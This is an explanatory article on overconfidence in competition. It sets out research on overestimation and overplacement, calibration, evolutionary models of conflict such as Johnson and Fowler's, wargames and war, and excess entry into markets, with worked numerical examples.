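# Self-overestimation in competition: when an inflated self-image is a disadvantage

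## What self-overestimation is and when it counts as a disadvantage

Self-overestimation is the belief that one's ability, chance of success or worth is higher than it is. A person, a firm or an AI system that predicts how well it will do at a task can hold such a belief. Psychologists and economists mostly study it in people, under the name of overconfidence. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) lists wars, strikes, litigation, failed businesses and stock market bubbles among the things that researchers have attributed to it. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) cites other researchers who credit it with success in investing, positions of influence and the founding of companies. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because researchers use "overconfidence" for several errors and "disadvantage"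 can mean several kinds of harm.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

A student who gets three answers right on a ten-question quiz but believes he got five has overestimated himself. A student who thinks she had the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself, or ranked herself too high. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimates are accurate. Researchers test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile, and such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Moore and Healy, who proposed this three-way division, found that about 64% of the empirical studies of overconfidence dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and only 5% with overplacement.

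People who overestimate their own performance don't necessarily think they did better than others. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their performance but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this pattern without assuming vanity. Suppose someone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is hard and everybody scores 2. Her gut feeling is that she got about 2, but she knows gut feelings are noisy, so she settles on a figure between 2 and 5. She knows even less about how others did, because her only evidence is that she found the quiz hard, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to 5. If the difficulty of the quiz, individual skill and the noise in gut feelings all vary by the same amount, Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability in the light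 of evidence) gives 3 for her own score and 4 for everyone else's. She has overestimated her score by a point and ranked herself below people who got the same score. On an easy quiz where everybody scores 8, the same calculation gives 7 for her and 6 for the others.

This matters in competition because prizes usually depend on rank. Moore and Healy mention an experiment in which participants, on average, gave themselves only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. Such people may well overestimate how many questions they will get right, but they will still decline to compete.

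All of this concerns capability, the belief that "I will succeed". The belief that "I deserve more" concerns worth. A translator may know exactly how good her work is and still think she deserves twice what any client would pay. People who overestimate their capability misjudge their chances of success, so they typically take on too much. Those who overestimate their worth typically turn down too much, because they hold out for better terms. Worth is also harder to check, since it has no equivalent of a quiz score and what somebody deserves is partly a moral question. The most workable benchmark is probably what well-informed buyers would pay or what the person could get elsewhere.

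### Calibration and discrimination

One way to detect overestimation is to ask people for their chance of success and compare it with how often they succeed. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017) did this with players of an anagram game. Calibration is how closely the stated chances match the success rates, so well-calibrated people solve 70% of the tasks they give a 70% chance. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks one will solve than to tasks one will fail, whatever the average probability given. The table below shows four imaginary forecasters, who each face equal numbers of easy and hard tasks and solve 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones.

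| Forecaster | Stated chance, easy tasks | Stated chance, hard tasks | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 55% | 55% | Yes | No |
| Cleo | 95% | 45% | No, 15 points too high | Yes |
| Dev | 90% | 90% | No, 35 points too high on average | No |

Ben is calibrated because he solves 55% of the tasks he attempts, as he predicts, but his forecasts don't help him choose between tasks. Cleo overrates herself on every task but sorts them as well as Ada does.

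### The dispute over better-than-average data

The best-known evidence for human overconfidence comes from surveys like one by the psychologist Ola Svenson in 1981, in which 77% of Swedish subjects said they were safer drivers than the median driver. Only half of them can be, but Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that this result does not show that any of the subjects misjudged themselves.

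Their example comes from an earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007). There are fifteen drivers, five each of low, medium and high skill. In a given period, a low-skilled driver has an accident with probability 4/5, a medium-skilled driver with probability 2/5 and a high-skilled driver never. At first nobody knows their own type. After one period, nine drivers on average have had no accident: all five of high skill, three of medium skill and one of low skill. Each of the nine can work out that they have a 5/9 chance of being in the top third, so each has good reason to claim to be better than average. Hence 60% of the drivers rank themselves above the median, and nobody has made a mistake. Their beliefs are also correct in total, since nine drivers with a 5/9 chance each add up to five highly skilled drivers, the actual number.

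Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, prove a limit on how many people can rationally rate themselves highly. If a fraction *x* of a population believes, with probability at least *q*, that they are in the top fraction *y*, those beliefs can be rational only if *q* times *x* is no greater than *y*. If the beliefs are sound, at least *q* times *x* of the population must really be in the top group, which has room only for *y*. If people say they are above the median when they think it more likely than not, nearly everybody can rationally say so. By the same standard, up to 40% can rationally place themselves in the top 20%. Svenson's Swedish answers pass this kind of test. Among his American subjects, 46% put themselves in the top 20% for driving skill, which Benoît and Dubra count as an excess of 6 percentage points, where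 a naive reading would give 26. Even the smaller figure assumes that these drivers meant they had at least an even chance of being in the top 20%, and Svenson did not ask them.

The criticism doesn't explain all overplacement. Benoît and colleagues had people choose between $10 bets on their own quiz scores and $10 bets on drawing a poker chip from a bag. In two experiments with easy quizzes, people were more confident in themselves than rational updating allows, though not on every test the researchers ran. Protte describes a study by Merkle and Weber (2011) that asked people how likely they were to land in each part of the ranking. Rational updating failed to account for the answers in four of six domains. So the bias is probably real, at least on easy tasks, but counting the people who think they are above average is a poor way to measure its size.

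A similar problem arises with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that low performers vastly overestimate their performance while high performers judge theirs more accurately. A test score reflects both skill and luck. People who have a bad day score below their true level, so a sensible estimate of their skill looks inflated next to the score. *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* points out that measurement error alone can produce a negative relation between performance and overestimation, even when skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

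Experiments with money at stake were meant to avoid the problems of questionnaires of this sort. In 2005, Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini let groups vote on how to hand out a bonus. Either the top half on a vocabulary test would get it, or each person would roll a die with an even chance of winning. Anyone who expected to finish in the top half should vote for the test. When the test was hard and the money was real, only 39% voted for it, which Hoelzl and Rustichini interpreted as underplacement. Protte suspected that people had other reasons to choose the die, e.g. that with luck more than half the group could win. He reran this condition online in late 2024, replacing the vocabulary test with twenty verbal analogies. One group voted between the test and a lottery modelled on the die roll, and the other voted between the test and a draw with exactly 50 winners among 100 people.

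The design of the lottery made no detectable difference. Most participants in both groups voted for the test (74.4% and 71.7%), which reverses the original result. Judging only by the scores, I think the most likely reason is that Protte's test was easier. Participants solved 12.8 out of 20 items on average, compared with about 7 in the original hard condition, and overplacement usually appears on easier tasks. But the participants rated the test as difficult, and Protte regards the reasons for the reversal as largely unclear.

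The votes are compatible with sound beliefs, even though they look like overplacement. Across all 272 usable participants, 64.1% of those who chose the test finished in the top half (Protte gave people exactly at the median the benefit of the doubt), so betting on themselves served them better, on average, than a lottery at even odds. Of those who chose the lottery, 78.8% finished in the bottom half, so most of them also chose well. Participants did overestimate their absolute scores, by about 1.1 items. But their votes didn't depend only on how well they expected to do. About 41% of those who predicted a score no better than the group's average still voted for the test, and many test voters explained that bonuses should go to merit or that they preferred to control the outcome themselves.

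### Four meanings of disadvantage

A plainly false belief can hurt its holder in one sense but not in another. For example, a street might have a single café that makes a profit of €100 a day. A newcomer who overrates her cooking opens a second one, both cafés cut their prices, and she loses €10 a day while the older café, with its larger staff, loses €20. If she had judged her cooking accurately, she would have stayed out and lost nothing. She therefore suffers an absolute disadvantage, meaning that she earns less than she would with accurate beliefs. She suffers no relative disadvantage, because her rival earns less than she does.

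Evolutionary models judge a belief by its survival under selection, that is, by whether its carriers multiply. If new founders copy whichever café is doing better, they will copy hers, and the habit of overrating one's cooking will spread although it loses money. Whether the group loses depends on who is counted in it. The two owners together have gone from a profit of €100 to a loss of €30, but their customers now eat more cheaply and may have gained more than the owners lost.

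High average earnings can also come with a low chance of survival. Suppose a gambler is so sure of winning that he stakes his entire wealth on an even-money bet ten times in a row, though his actual chance of winning each bet is 60%. His expected wealth at the end is about six times what he started with, but he has only a 0.6% chance of having any wealth left.

### An agent facing only chance

The simplest case has no rivals in it. An agent may accept or refuse a gamble that pays a gain *G* with probability *p* and costs a loss *L* otherwise. Refusing pays nothing. The expected value of accepting is

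*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* = *p*(*G* + *L*) − *L*,

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). Call this the threshold. An agent that wants the highest expected payoff accepts when the probability it believes in is above the threshold.

Now suppose the believed probability is higher than the true one. If both are above the threshold, the agent accepts, and if neither is, it refuses, just as it would with accurate beliefs. The decision changes only when the true *p* is at or below the threshold and the believed *p* is above it, so overestimation can only add gambles with an expected value of zero or less. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent with a true *p* of 0.4 and a believed *p* of 0.6 expects to gain 0.2 per gamble but loses 0.2 on average. Over a hundred gambles, it wins about 40 and loses about 60, for a net loss of about 20.

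The loss from overestimation grows faster than the error. Suppose the agent is offered many gambles at these stakes, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and overestimates its chances by the same amount each time. An error of 10 percentage points reduces its average payoff by 0.01 per gamble offered, and an error of 20 points reduces it by 0.04. The larger error makes the agent accept twice as many bad gambles, and the average expected loss on each is twice as large.

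An error in self-estimation does no harm unless it crosses the threshold for accepting a task, so a forecaster with good discrimination between easy and hard tasks can overrate herself and still choose well. If the four forecasters are offered their tasks at even stakes, Ada and Cleo accept the easy tasks and refuse the hard ones, and each earns an average of 0.6 for every pair of tasks (one easy, one hard). Ben and Dev accept everything and average 0.2. Ben is calibrated overall, but he still accepts the hard tasks because he believes he has a 55% chance on them when the true chance is 30%. His overall record would never reveal this error. Cleo's advantage is fragile. If she overrated herself by 25 points instead of 15, she would put her chance on the hard tasks at 55%, accept them, and do no better than Dev.

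In the anagram game run by Lévy-Garboua and colleagues, some players were on the wrong side of such a threshold. The 410 participants, in Paris and Montreal, first played an easy level. Those who passed could stop with €10 or go on to a harder middle level that paid €14 for success and €4 for failure. Going on therefore risked €6 to gain €4, which breaks even at a 60% chance of success. Players who cleared the middle level could then try a final one, which paid €26 for success and €11 for failure. This made going on more attractive, but even a player certain to win the final level needed a 27% chance of clearing the middle one. Of the slowest third of participants, 102 passed the easy level and about 55 of them went on. Five cleared the middle level. Even if all five had then won the €26, the 55 would have averaged about €6 each, less than the €10 they could have kept by stopping. Some may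 have given up money for the fun of playing on, but the players' stated chances of success on the difficult levels were also too high, as the proof would lead one to expect.

The proof assumes that nobody reacts to the agent's belief, that the belief does not change the true *p*, and that the agent decides correctly given what it believes. If one of these assumptions fails, a false belief could still help the agent. Rivals who see or infer the belief might give way, as in bargaining (the commitment effect). The belief might raise the agent's effort or persistence and so become partly true (the motivation effect). It might also offset another fault in how the agent decides, as when overestimating the odds leads an overly cautious person to take worthwhile gambles (a compensating error).

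## Fighting over a prize

An agent that faces only chance can't gain by overrating itself, but in a contest the result also depends on whether a rival competes. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) presents the best-known model in which this makes overconfidence an advantage. Rivals in the model never learn how confident an individual is, and confidence makes nobody stronger, so the gain doesn't come from the commitment effect or the motivation effect. Critics argue that the individuals decide by a poor rule, and that overconfidence is a compensating error that happens to correct it.

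### The model

Two individuals meet over a prize worth *r*. Each has a certain capability, and the more capable one wins if they fight. Both must decide whether to claim the prize. If only one does, he takes it for free. If both do, they fight and each pays a cost *c*, so the winner ends up with *r* − *c* and the loser with −*c*. If neither claims the prize, neither gets anything. An individual's expected fitness is

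*p_W*(*r* − *c*) − *p_L* *c* + *p_O* *r*,

where *p_W* is the chance of winning a fight, *p_L* the chance of losing one and *p_O* the chance of taking the prize unopposed. The fittest individuals leave the most offspring or attract the most imitators, so their level of confidence spreads.

If everyone could see exactly how strong everyone else was, the weaker individual would always withdraw and nobody would fight. Johnson and Fowler therefore add an error to what each individual sees. In the simpler, binomial version of the model, a rival looks stronger than he is by *ε* half the time and weaker by *ε* the other half. Individuals also misjudge their own capability by a fixed amount *k*, which is positive for the overconfident, negative for the underconfident and zero for the accurate. An individual claims the prize whenever he believes he is stronger than his rival. The size of the prize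 and the cost of fighting do not affect this decision.

Suppose Ines has a strength of 50, the error *ε* is 10, and she overrates herself by the same amount, so she believes her strength is 60. A rival with a strength of 45 looks to her like a 35 or a 55. Either way, she thinks she is stronger and claims the prize. Even a rival of 49 never looks stronger than 59, so she never abandons a contest she would win. But a rival of 65 looks like a 55 half of the time. She then claims the prize, and if he claims it too, she loses the fight. If she saw herself accurately, she would let him have the prize, but she would also give way to the rival of 45 whenever he looked like a 55.

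Suppose she now meets 80 rivals whose strengths range evenly from 30 to 70. Like her, they all overrate themselves by 10. A fight subtracts 1 from the payoff. The table shows her payoff with three different beliefs about herself.

| Ines's belief about her strength | Prizes won | Fights won | Fights lost | Net gain, prize of 2 | Net gain, prize of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (overconfident) | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
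| 50 (accurate) | 30 | 15 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| 40 (underconfident) | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Half of her weaker rivals fight back, so she has to fight for half of the prizes she wins. Her stronger rivals are overconfident too, so they never give way, and she loses whenever she claims a prize against one of them. The extra prizes are worth the defeats when the prize is 2, but not when it is 1.

### When overconfidence takes over

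In this example, overconfidence and underconfidence do equally well when the prize is worth 1.5 times the cost of a fight. Overconfident Ines claims 20 winnable prizes that underconfident Ines would leave, and 20 hopeless ones. A winnable prize is worth *r* − *c*/2 on average, because the weaker rival fights back half the time. A hopeless claim loses *c*. One of each is worth *r* − 3*c*/2 in total, which is positive when *r*/*c* exceeds 3/2. Johnson and Fowler prove that above this ratio, a population with *k* = *ε* resists invasion by individuals with any other level of confidence.

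Overconfidence is an advantage at a much lower *r*/*c* when rivals are timid. Suppose that everyone else underrates themselves by *ε*. They claim a prize only when they are stronger, and in close contests they give up half of the time even then. In a close contest against a weaker rival, an overconfident newcomer takes the prize unopposed and gains *r*. Against a stronger rival, who gives up half of the time, a claim is worth *r*/2 − *c*/2 on average. The two values add up to 3*r*/2 − *c*/2, which is positive when *r*/*c* is greater than 1/3. Below that ratio, the underconfident population is stable.

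When *r*/*c* is between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and the overconfident make up a fraction (3*r* − *c*)/(*r* + 2*c*) of the population. If the prize is worth as much as a fight costs, that fraction is two thirds. An accurate population can also be stable here, but only if people judge their rivals fairly well. When capabilities follow a bell curve, an accurate population is unstable at any stakes once *ε* exceeds about 1.34 standard deviations of the difference in strength between two individuals. The binomial version has a fifth equilibrium, in which accurate individuals coexist with very underconfident ones (*k* = −2*ε*), but only with low stakes and moderate uncertainty.

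Making every misjudgement the same size is a bit artificial, so in the second version of the model errors follow a normal distribution, with small ones common and large ones rare. Johnson and Fowler had to solve this version by simulation. Overconfidence now takes over when *r*/*c* exceeds about 0.7, which includes cases where a fight costs more than the prize is worth. Below that, underconfidence takes over, and accuracy is stable only at the exact point where the two balance. The threshold stays at about 0.7 when three individuals compete for each prize. It falls to 0.6 if a fight costs winners 80% of what it costs losers, and to 0.45 if it costs them 20%.

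In both versions, the best amount of bias grows with uncertainty. If Ines could misjudge her rivals by 20 points instead of 10, she would have to overrate herself by 20 to be sure of claiming every prize she could win. Among overconfident rivals, overrating herself by more than the error would only add defeats, since she would already be claiming every prize she could win. When fights are very harmful, more underconfidence is better as uncertainty grows. Johnson and Fowler conclude that overconfidence should be most extreme in unfamiliar settings with large prizes, such as international relations and new technologies. They add that it may also be most dangerous in these settings.

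### Everyone can end up poorer

Overconfidence spreads in the model because it helps individuals, but it can make the population worse off. Johnson and Fowler show a sample run with a prize of 2, a cost of 1 and an error of one standard deviation. The run starts with a thousand accurate individuals, and overconfident mutants take over. The table gives the average payoff per meeting at these values, calculated from the model's rules.

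| | Accurate rivals | Overconfident rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate individual | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident individual (*k* = *ε*) | 0.85 | 0.52 |

An individual does better by being overconfident, whatever her rivals believe. But when everyone is overconfident, each earns 0.52, compared with 0.66 in the accurate population. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by choosing an option that leaves everyone worse off when all choose it. In the accurate population, nobody claims the prize in 17% of meetings, and rivals fight in another 17%. In the overconfident population, someone always claims the prize, but rivals fight in 48% of meetings. An individual who returned to accuracy while the others stayed overconfident would earn 0.33 instead of 0.52, so overconfidence does not put her at an absolute disadvantage, in the sense introduced earlier.

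The model also includes the older Hawk-Dove game, which biologists use to study animal fights, as a special case. In that game, Hawks always fight and Doves always retreat. A Hawk is an individual with infinite overconfidence, who claims every prize, and a Dove is one with infinite underconfidence, who claims none. If these are the only two types and *r* is less than 2*c*, the population settles into a mixture in which a fraction 2*r*/(*r* + 2*c*) are Hawks. An individual with *k* = *ε* can invade this mixture, as well as a population of only Hawks or only Doves. Although she misjudges herself, she takes some account of her rival's strength, so she avoids the hopeless fights that Hawks get into and takes the easy prizes that Doves leave behind.

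### Does the bias only repair a bad rule?

A false belief does not always lead to a bad choice. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) distinguish cognitive biases, which are errors in what an individual believes, from outcome biases, which are errors in what it does. They argue that outcome biases are suboptimal but that cognitive biases can be optimal. They consider explanations based on overestimating one's chances in conflicts still lacking in crucial respects.

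In the table of Ines's earnings, accurate Ines earns less than overconfident Ines, but both use the same crude rule. They claim a prize whenever they think they are stronger, even if the prize is tiny and a fight would be ruinous. How would she do if she judged her own strength accurately and also weighed the prize against what she could lose in a fight?

Suppose a rival looks like a 55 to her. In this example, his real strength is equally likely to be 45 or 65. If it is 65, he will claim the prize and she will lose *c*. If it is 45, she will win, but he will fight back half of the time, so she can expect *r* − *c*/2. The expected value of claiming is the average of the two, *r*/2 − 3*c*/4. With *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, this is 0.25, so she should claim the prize even though the rival looks stronger. The same is true for any rival who looks less than 10 points stronger. Anyone who looks more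 than 10 points stronger really is stronger and will fight, so she should leave him alone. Overconfident Ines makes exactly these claims, so accurate Ines now earns the same 40.

If the prize falls to 1, the same calculation gives −0.25. Accurate Ines then claims a prize only if the rival looks at least 10 points weaker, and she earns 10. Overconfident Ines carries on as before and earns nothing. So an accurate belief with a good decision rule does as well as overconfidence at the higher stakes and better at the lower ones. The example supports the critics. The model shows that a false belief can beat an accurate one when both come with a bad rule, but not that it can beat an accurate belief used well.

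Johnson and Fowler more or less accept the equivalence. A calculation in their supplementary material, much like the one above, shows that overconfident individuals behave as if they were working out the expected payoff of each claim and comparing it with a risk premium, the extra payoff that somebody demands for taking a risk. Johnson and Fowler value a claim against a rival who looks slightly stronger at *r*/4 − 3*c*/4, but this leaves out the prizes won in fights against rivals who prove weaker. The correct value is *r*/2 − 3*c*/4. It turns positive at *r*/*c* = 3/2, exactly where the population becomes overconfident, so the correction strengthens their point. In their view, overconfidence is a short-cut that gives the same results as a much more demanding calculation.

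*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) offers several reasons why evolution might produce a biased belief instead of a good decision rule. The bias may use fewer biological resources or allow faster reactions. It may also be easier to evolve, because the brain already has the machinery for it. Finally, natural selection works by small improvements. If every path to a better decision rule leads through intermediate forms that do worse than the current one, selection will never produce the better rule, and a bias may be the best option available.

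These reasons belong to error management theory, which deals with cases where some mistakes do more harm than others. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm. A false alarm over burnt toast is a nuisance, but a missed fire can kill, so manufacturers make alarms that go off too often. According to the theory, evolution has shaped human judgement in the same way. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, write that its central claim is that cognitive biases may be design features rather than flaws.

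The smoke alarm illustrates the critics' point at least as well. A manufacturer can build an alarm that measures smoke correctly and goes off at a low reading. Similarly, a person can believe that the road is probably clear and still look before crossing, because a mistake could be fatal. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy could manage the errors without any false belief. They reply that people often lack the information to follow it and would find the calculation demanding. That seems plausible for much of human evolution, but the difficulty of building a good decision-maker is no reason to prefer the bias in one that already decides well.

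### Other errors that overconfidence can offset

The same logic applies outside fights. Gannon and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, review several models in which a biased belief corrects a different fault in the decision-maker. In one of these models, by Zhang, evolution gives risk-averse individuals an optimistic belief. Gannon and Zhang compare the process to how Microsoft patches Office without ever rewriting it from scratch, an analogy they take from the economist Jeffrey Ely.

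For example, suppose someone feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. He should accept an even-money bet if his chance of winning exceeds 50%, but he accepts only if he thinks it exceeds 67%. He therefore turns down a bet that he has a 60% chance of winning, although it would earn him 20% of his stake on average. If he overrates his chances by 17 percentage points, he will accept every even-money bet that he should.

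But this correction only fits even-money bets. If he stands to lose 4 and gain 1, he should demand an 80% chance of success, and his dislike of losses makes him demand 89%. The 17 points he adds to his chances now overcorrect, so he accepts bets he has only a 72% chance of winning. Ines had the same problem when the prize shrank. A compensating error is most useful when the stakes stay roughly constant, or when it is harder to change how one decides than what one believes.

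### When rivals can see the belief

Gannon and Zhang's own model removes the crude rule. All players have the same ability, so the true chance of winning a fight is always one half, but players differ in what they believe their chance is. Each player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Fighting reduces each party's payoff by *c*. The winner gets *R*, and the loser gets a smaller amount *r*, as does anyone who declines to fight. A player who chooses to fight gets *R* without losing *c* if the opponent backs down.

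A player who expects her rival to fight will still fight if she puts her own chance of winning above *c*/(*R* − *r*). If *R* is 6, *r* is 3 and *c* is 2, this critical belief is 2/3. A player who correctly believes she has an even chance will back down if she knows her rival will fight, because fighting would give her 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 on average and backing down gives her 3.

If players can see each other's beliefs, those above the critical level have a large advantage. Accurate players see that they will fight no matter what and give way, so the overconfident player gets 6 and the accurate one gets 3. This commitment effect weakens as overconfidence spreads, because two overconfident players who meet will fight and average 2.5 each. With these numbers, the population stabilizes when 75% to 86% of players are above the critical level, depending on how well accurate players coordinate with each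 other. In general, over half of the players end up overconfident whenever the cost of fighting is between (*R* − *r*)/2 and *R* − *r*.

When players can't see each other's beliefs, overconfidence loses its advantage. Gannon and Zhang find that most of the population can still be overconfident, but that accurate players do just as well. Enough players fight to make fighting and backing down equally good for someone who knows her true chances. The equilibrium determines how often people fight, but does little to determine whether they are overconfident or accurate. So when players use a good decision rule, overconfidence helps in this game only if others can see it. Hidden overconfidence is an advantage in Johnson and Fowler's model, but its players use a poor decision rule.

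The result also depends on how much harm fighting does. If it does little, everybody fights, and if it does enough, nobody does. In both cases the overconfident do as well as everyone else. In one variant that Gannon and Zhang describe, misjudging one's ability makes fighting more harmful, for example because an overconfident fighter prepares badly. The overconfident then die out, and accurate players win. Since all players are equally able, the model doesn't cover a weak but overconfident player meeting a rival who knows they are stronger and has no reason to back down.

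### When bluffing evolves too

Rivals usually see how someone presents himself but can only guess at what he believes about himself. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) therefore lets self-belief and self-presentation evolve separately. Each simulated player has a fixed real ability between 0 and 1. His overconfidence is the amount by which he overrates that ability, and his bluff is the amount by which he exaggerates it to others. He claims the prize if his own estimate of his ability exceeds the ability his rival presents. If both claim it, they fight, and the player with more real ability wins. Players compete with their neighbours on a network and tend to copy the overconfidence and bluffing of those who earn more.

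Without punishment, modest players die out first, because a bluff scares off rivals immediately. Once everyone bluffs, players with more overconfidence start to do better, and the population gets stuck with high levels of both. It is easy to see why overconfidence should follow bluffing. If everybody exaggerates by 0.5 and you take them at their word, an accurate view of yourself will make you give way to rivals who are weaker than you. Overrating yourself by 0.5 restores the correct comparison. So overconfidence is once more a compensating error, this time for being gullible. A player who knew how much the others exaggerated could subtract 0.5 from what they claimed and keep an accurate view of himself. (Some biologists think that self-deception also makes a bluff more convincing, but Li and colleagues do not assume this.)

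Li and colleagues also study what happens when losing a fight exposes a player's real ability. With some probability, the model resets the loser's overconfidence and bluffing to the lowest levels in the population. But bluffing prevents fights. Adding up the conditions for both players to claim the prize shows that they can fight only if their combined overconfidence exceeds their combined bluffing. The model therefore includes a general inclination to fight, which the researchers vary. When it is strong and losers are always reset, overconfidence almost disappears. Bluffing is harder to eliminate and remains above overconfidence throughout. The ratio of prize to cost, which determines the outcome in Johnson and Fowler's model, has little effect on overconfidence here.

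In this model, inflated beliefs mainly harm weak players, who lose most of the fights. They do the least harm to the strongest players, who often get the prize without a fight and usually win if there is one. Strong players therefore evolve above-average levels of both overconfidence and bluffing.

### Wars and wargames

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues tested part of this in *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), in which 200 people played the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, participants predicted their rank among all 200. On average they expected to finish well above the middle, and those with the highest expectations were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

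The average prediction is better evidence of bias than a count of people who think they are above average, because soundly expected ranks should average out to the middle. (Some participants may have reported their most likely rank instead, which needn't average out in this way.)

In the wargame, participants who expected to do better tended, if anything, to do worse. This is evidence against the idea that confidence alone brings success, but it doesn't show that overconfidence caused the poor results, since weaker players may have been less aware of how weak they were. It also doesn't refute Johnson and Fowler's model, in which overconfident individuals need not win a larger share of their fights. In the example above, Ines wins half of her fights when she is overconfident, 60% when she is accurate and all of them when she is underconfident. Overconfidence is still an advantage there because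 she collects more prizes in total.

*Fortune favours the bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) looks for a similar advantage in a simulation where states with different levels of confidence attack and conquer each other. Overconfident states came to dominate. They attempted more conquests and so accumulated more resources, and they more often attacked the same weak state at once, which forced it to split its defences. They also benefited when states were set to attack only if they had an overwhelming advantage in power, because accurate states then passed up many wars that they would probably have won. This last benefit is another case of one error compensating for another, since lowering the bar for an attack would have helped the accurate states just as much. The other two benefits come from attacking more often in a world where conquest makes the conqueror stronger, an assumption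 that was more realistic for much of history than it is today.

Historians have often noticed that both sides in a war expected to win. Political scientists call this mutual optimism and disagree about whether it can explain why wars happen. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of victory, at least one is wrong, but its estimate could still be reasonable given what it knows. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon pointed out that states have private information about their own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. Two sensible governments can therefore disagree about who would win, and miss a settlement that would have spared both the losses of fighting.

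Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay replied in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that rational optimism should disappear once each side notices that the other is willing to fight. Suppose that two states each know only their own strength, from 1 to 10. Victory is worth 100, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 10. Either state can insist on a settlement that gives each side 50. If states fight only when their strength is at least 7, a state with a strength of 7 never fights a weaker one, so it has at best an even chance of winning. War is worth at most 40 to it, which is less than the 50 it gets from a settlement, so it should settle. The same argument then applies to states with a strength of 8, then 9, then 10, until no state is willing to fight.

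This reasoning may not apply to overconfident leaders. A leader who is convinced that his country's strength is 10 when it is actually 7 doesn't think of himself as one of the weakest willing to fight, and two such leaders may well go to war. If Fey and Ramsay are right, mutual optimism of this kind suggests that the leaders' beliefs are biased.

*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, disputes the example's premise that either side can impose peace on its own, since a country under attack usually can't. The paper uses a standard model of a crisis, in which one state makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. The first state doesn't know how strong its rival is, so it may sensibly ask for a lot and accept some risk of war. If the rival is strong and refuses, they fight, and both may have been optimistic without either having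 made a mistake. In that case, evidence that both governments expected to win isn't enough to show that either was overconfident. One would also have to know what each could have learned about the other before the war.

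## Entering a crowded market

Someone who opens a restaurant, unlike a competitor facing one known rival, has to guess how many other people will open one and how good they will be. Most founders are optimistic anyway. Of almost 3,000 entrepreneurs in a 1988 study by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third put it at 100%. Only 39% thought that businesses like theirs had at least a 70% chance.

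Overconfidence is an obvious explanation when such businesses fail, but there are others. A firm may enter a market while profits are high and leave when they fall, having made money in between. Founders may also accept a high chance of failure because the profit from success would be large enough to justify it. Researchers can rarely tell from company records which explanation is right, so in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo created a small market in the laboratory.

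### Nine entrants for four places

Each player starts a round with $10 and learns the market's capacity, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8. All players then decide at the same time whether to enter. Those who stay out keep their $10. The best-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, share $50, and higher ranks get more. All other entrants lose their $10.

The game has two blocks of twelve rounds. Ranks are set by chance in one block and by how well players do at puzzles or in a quiz on sports and current events in the other. Players don't learn their ranks until the end, so they can't use early results to correct their view of themselves. They also forecast how many people will enter each round and earn money for correct forecasts. For half of the sessions, the invitation announced that earnings would depend on skill. Everyone who came to these sessions had volunteered for a skill contest and could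 work out that the others had too.

With a capacity of 4, the top four entrants gain $20, $15, $10 and $5. The table shows what happens as more people enter.

| Entrants | Combined profit | Average profit per entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $50 | $12.50 |
| 6 | $30 | $5.00 |
| 8 | $10 | $1.25 |
| 9 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | −$10 | −$1.00 |
| 12 | −$30 | −$2.50 |

Nine entrants, five more than the market's capacity, break even as a group. A tenth reduces the combined profit by $10. If chance determines the ranks, he expects to lose $1, and the other nine bear the rest, $1 each on average. If skill determines the ranks and he is the worst, he loses the full $10 and nobody else is affected. If he is the best, he gains $20, and the four players he pushes down a rank lose $30 between them.

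A market can be overcrowded even when no player is biased. Players who know their chances exactly and care only about their own money will keep entering until there are eight or nine of them, even though four could have shared the whole $50. Fischbacher and Thöni (2007) note in *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market* that markets in which only relative performance counts tend to attract inefficiently many entrants. Comparing entry in the skill rounds with entry in the chance rounds is therefore a better test for bias.

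### Forgetting who else has volunteered

Camerer and Lovallo found that more players entered, and combined profits were lower, when ranks depended on skill than when they depended on chance. The gap was largest in the sessions where everyone had volunteered for a skill contest. A taste for risk doesn't easily explain the difference, because the same people played both kinds of round.

Players entered the skill rounds even though, given the number of entrants they predicted, they expected the average entrant to earn less than in the chance rounds. Expecting few competitors therefore doesn't seem to explain why they entered. They thought they would make money while other entrants lost it. One player may well be right about this, but they can't all be right when the entrants lose money as a group.

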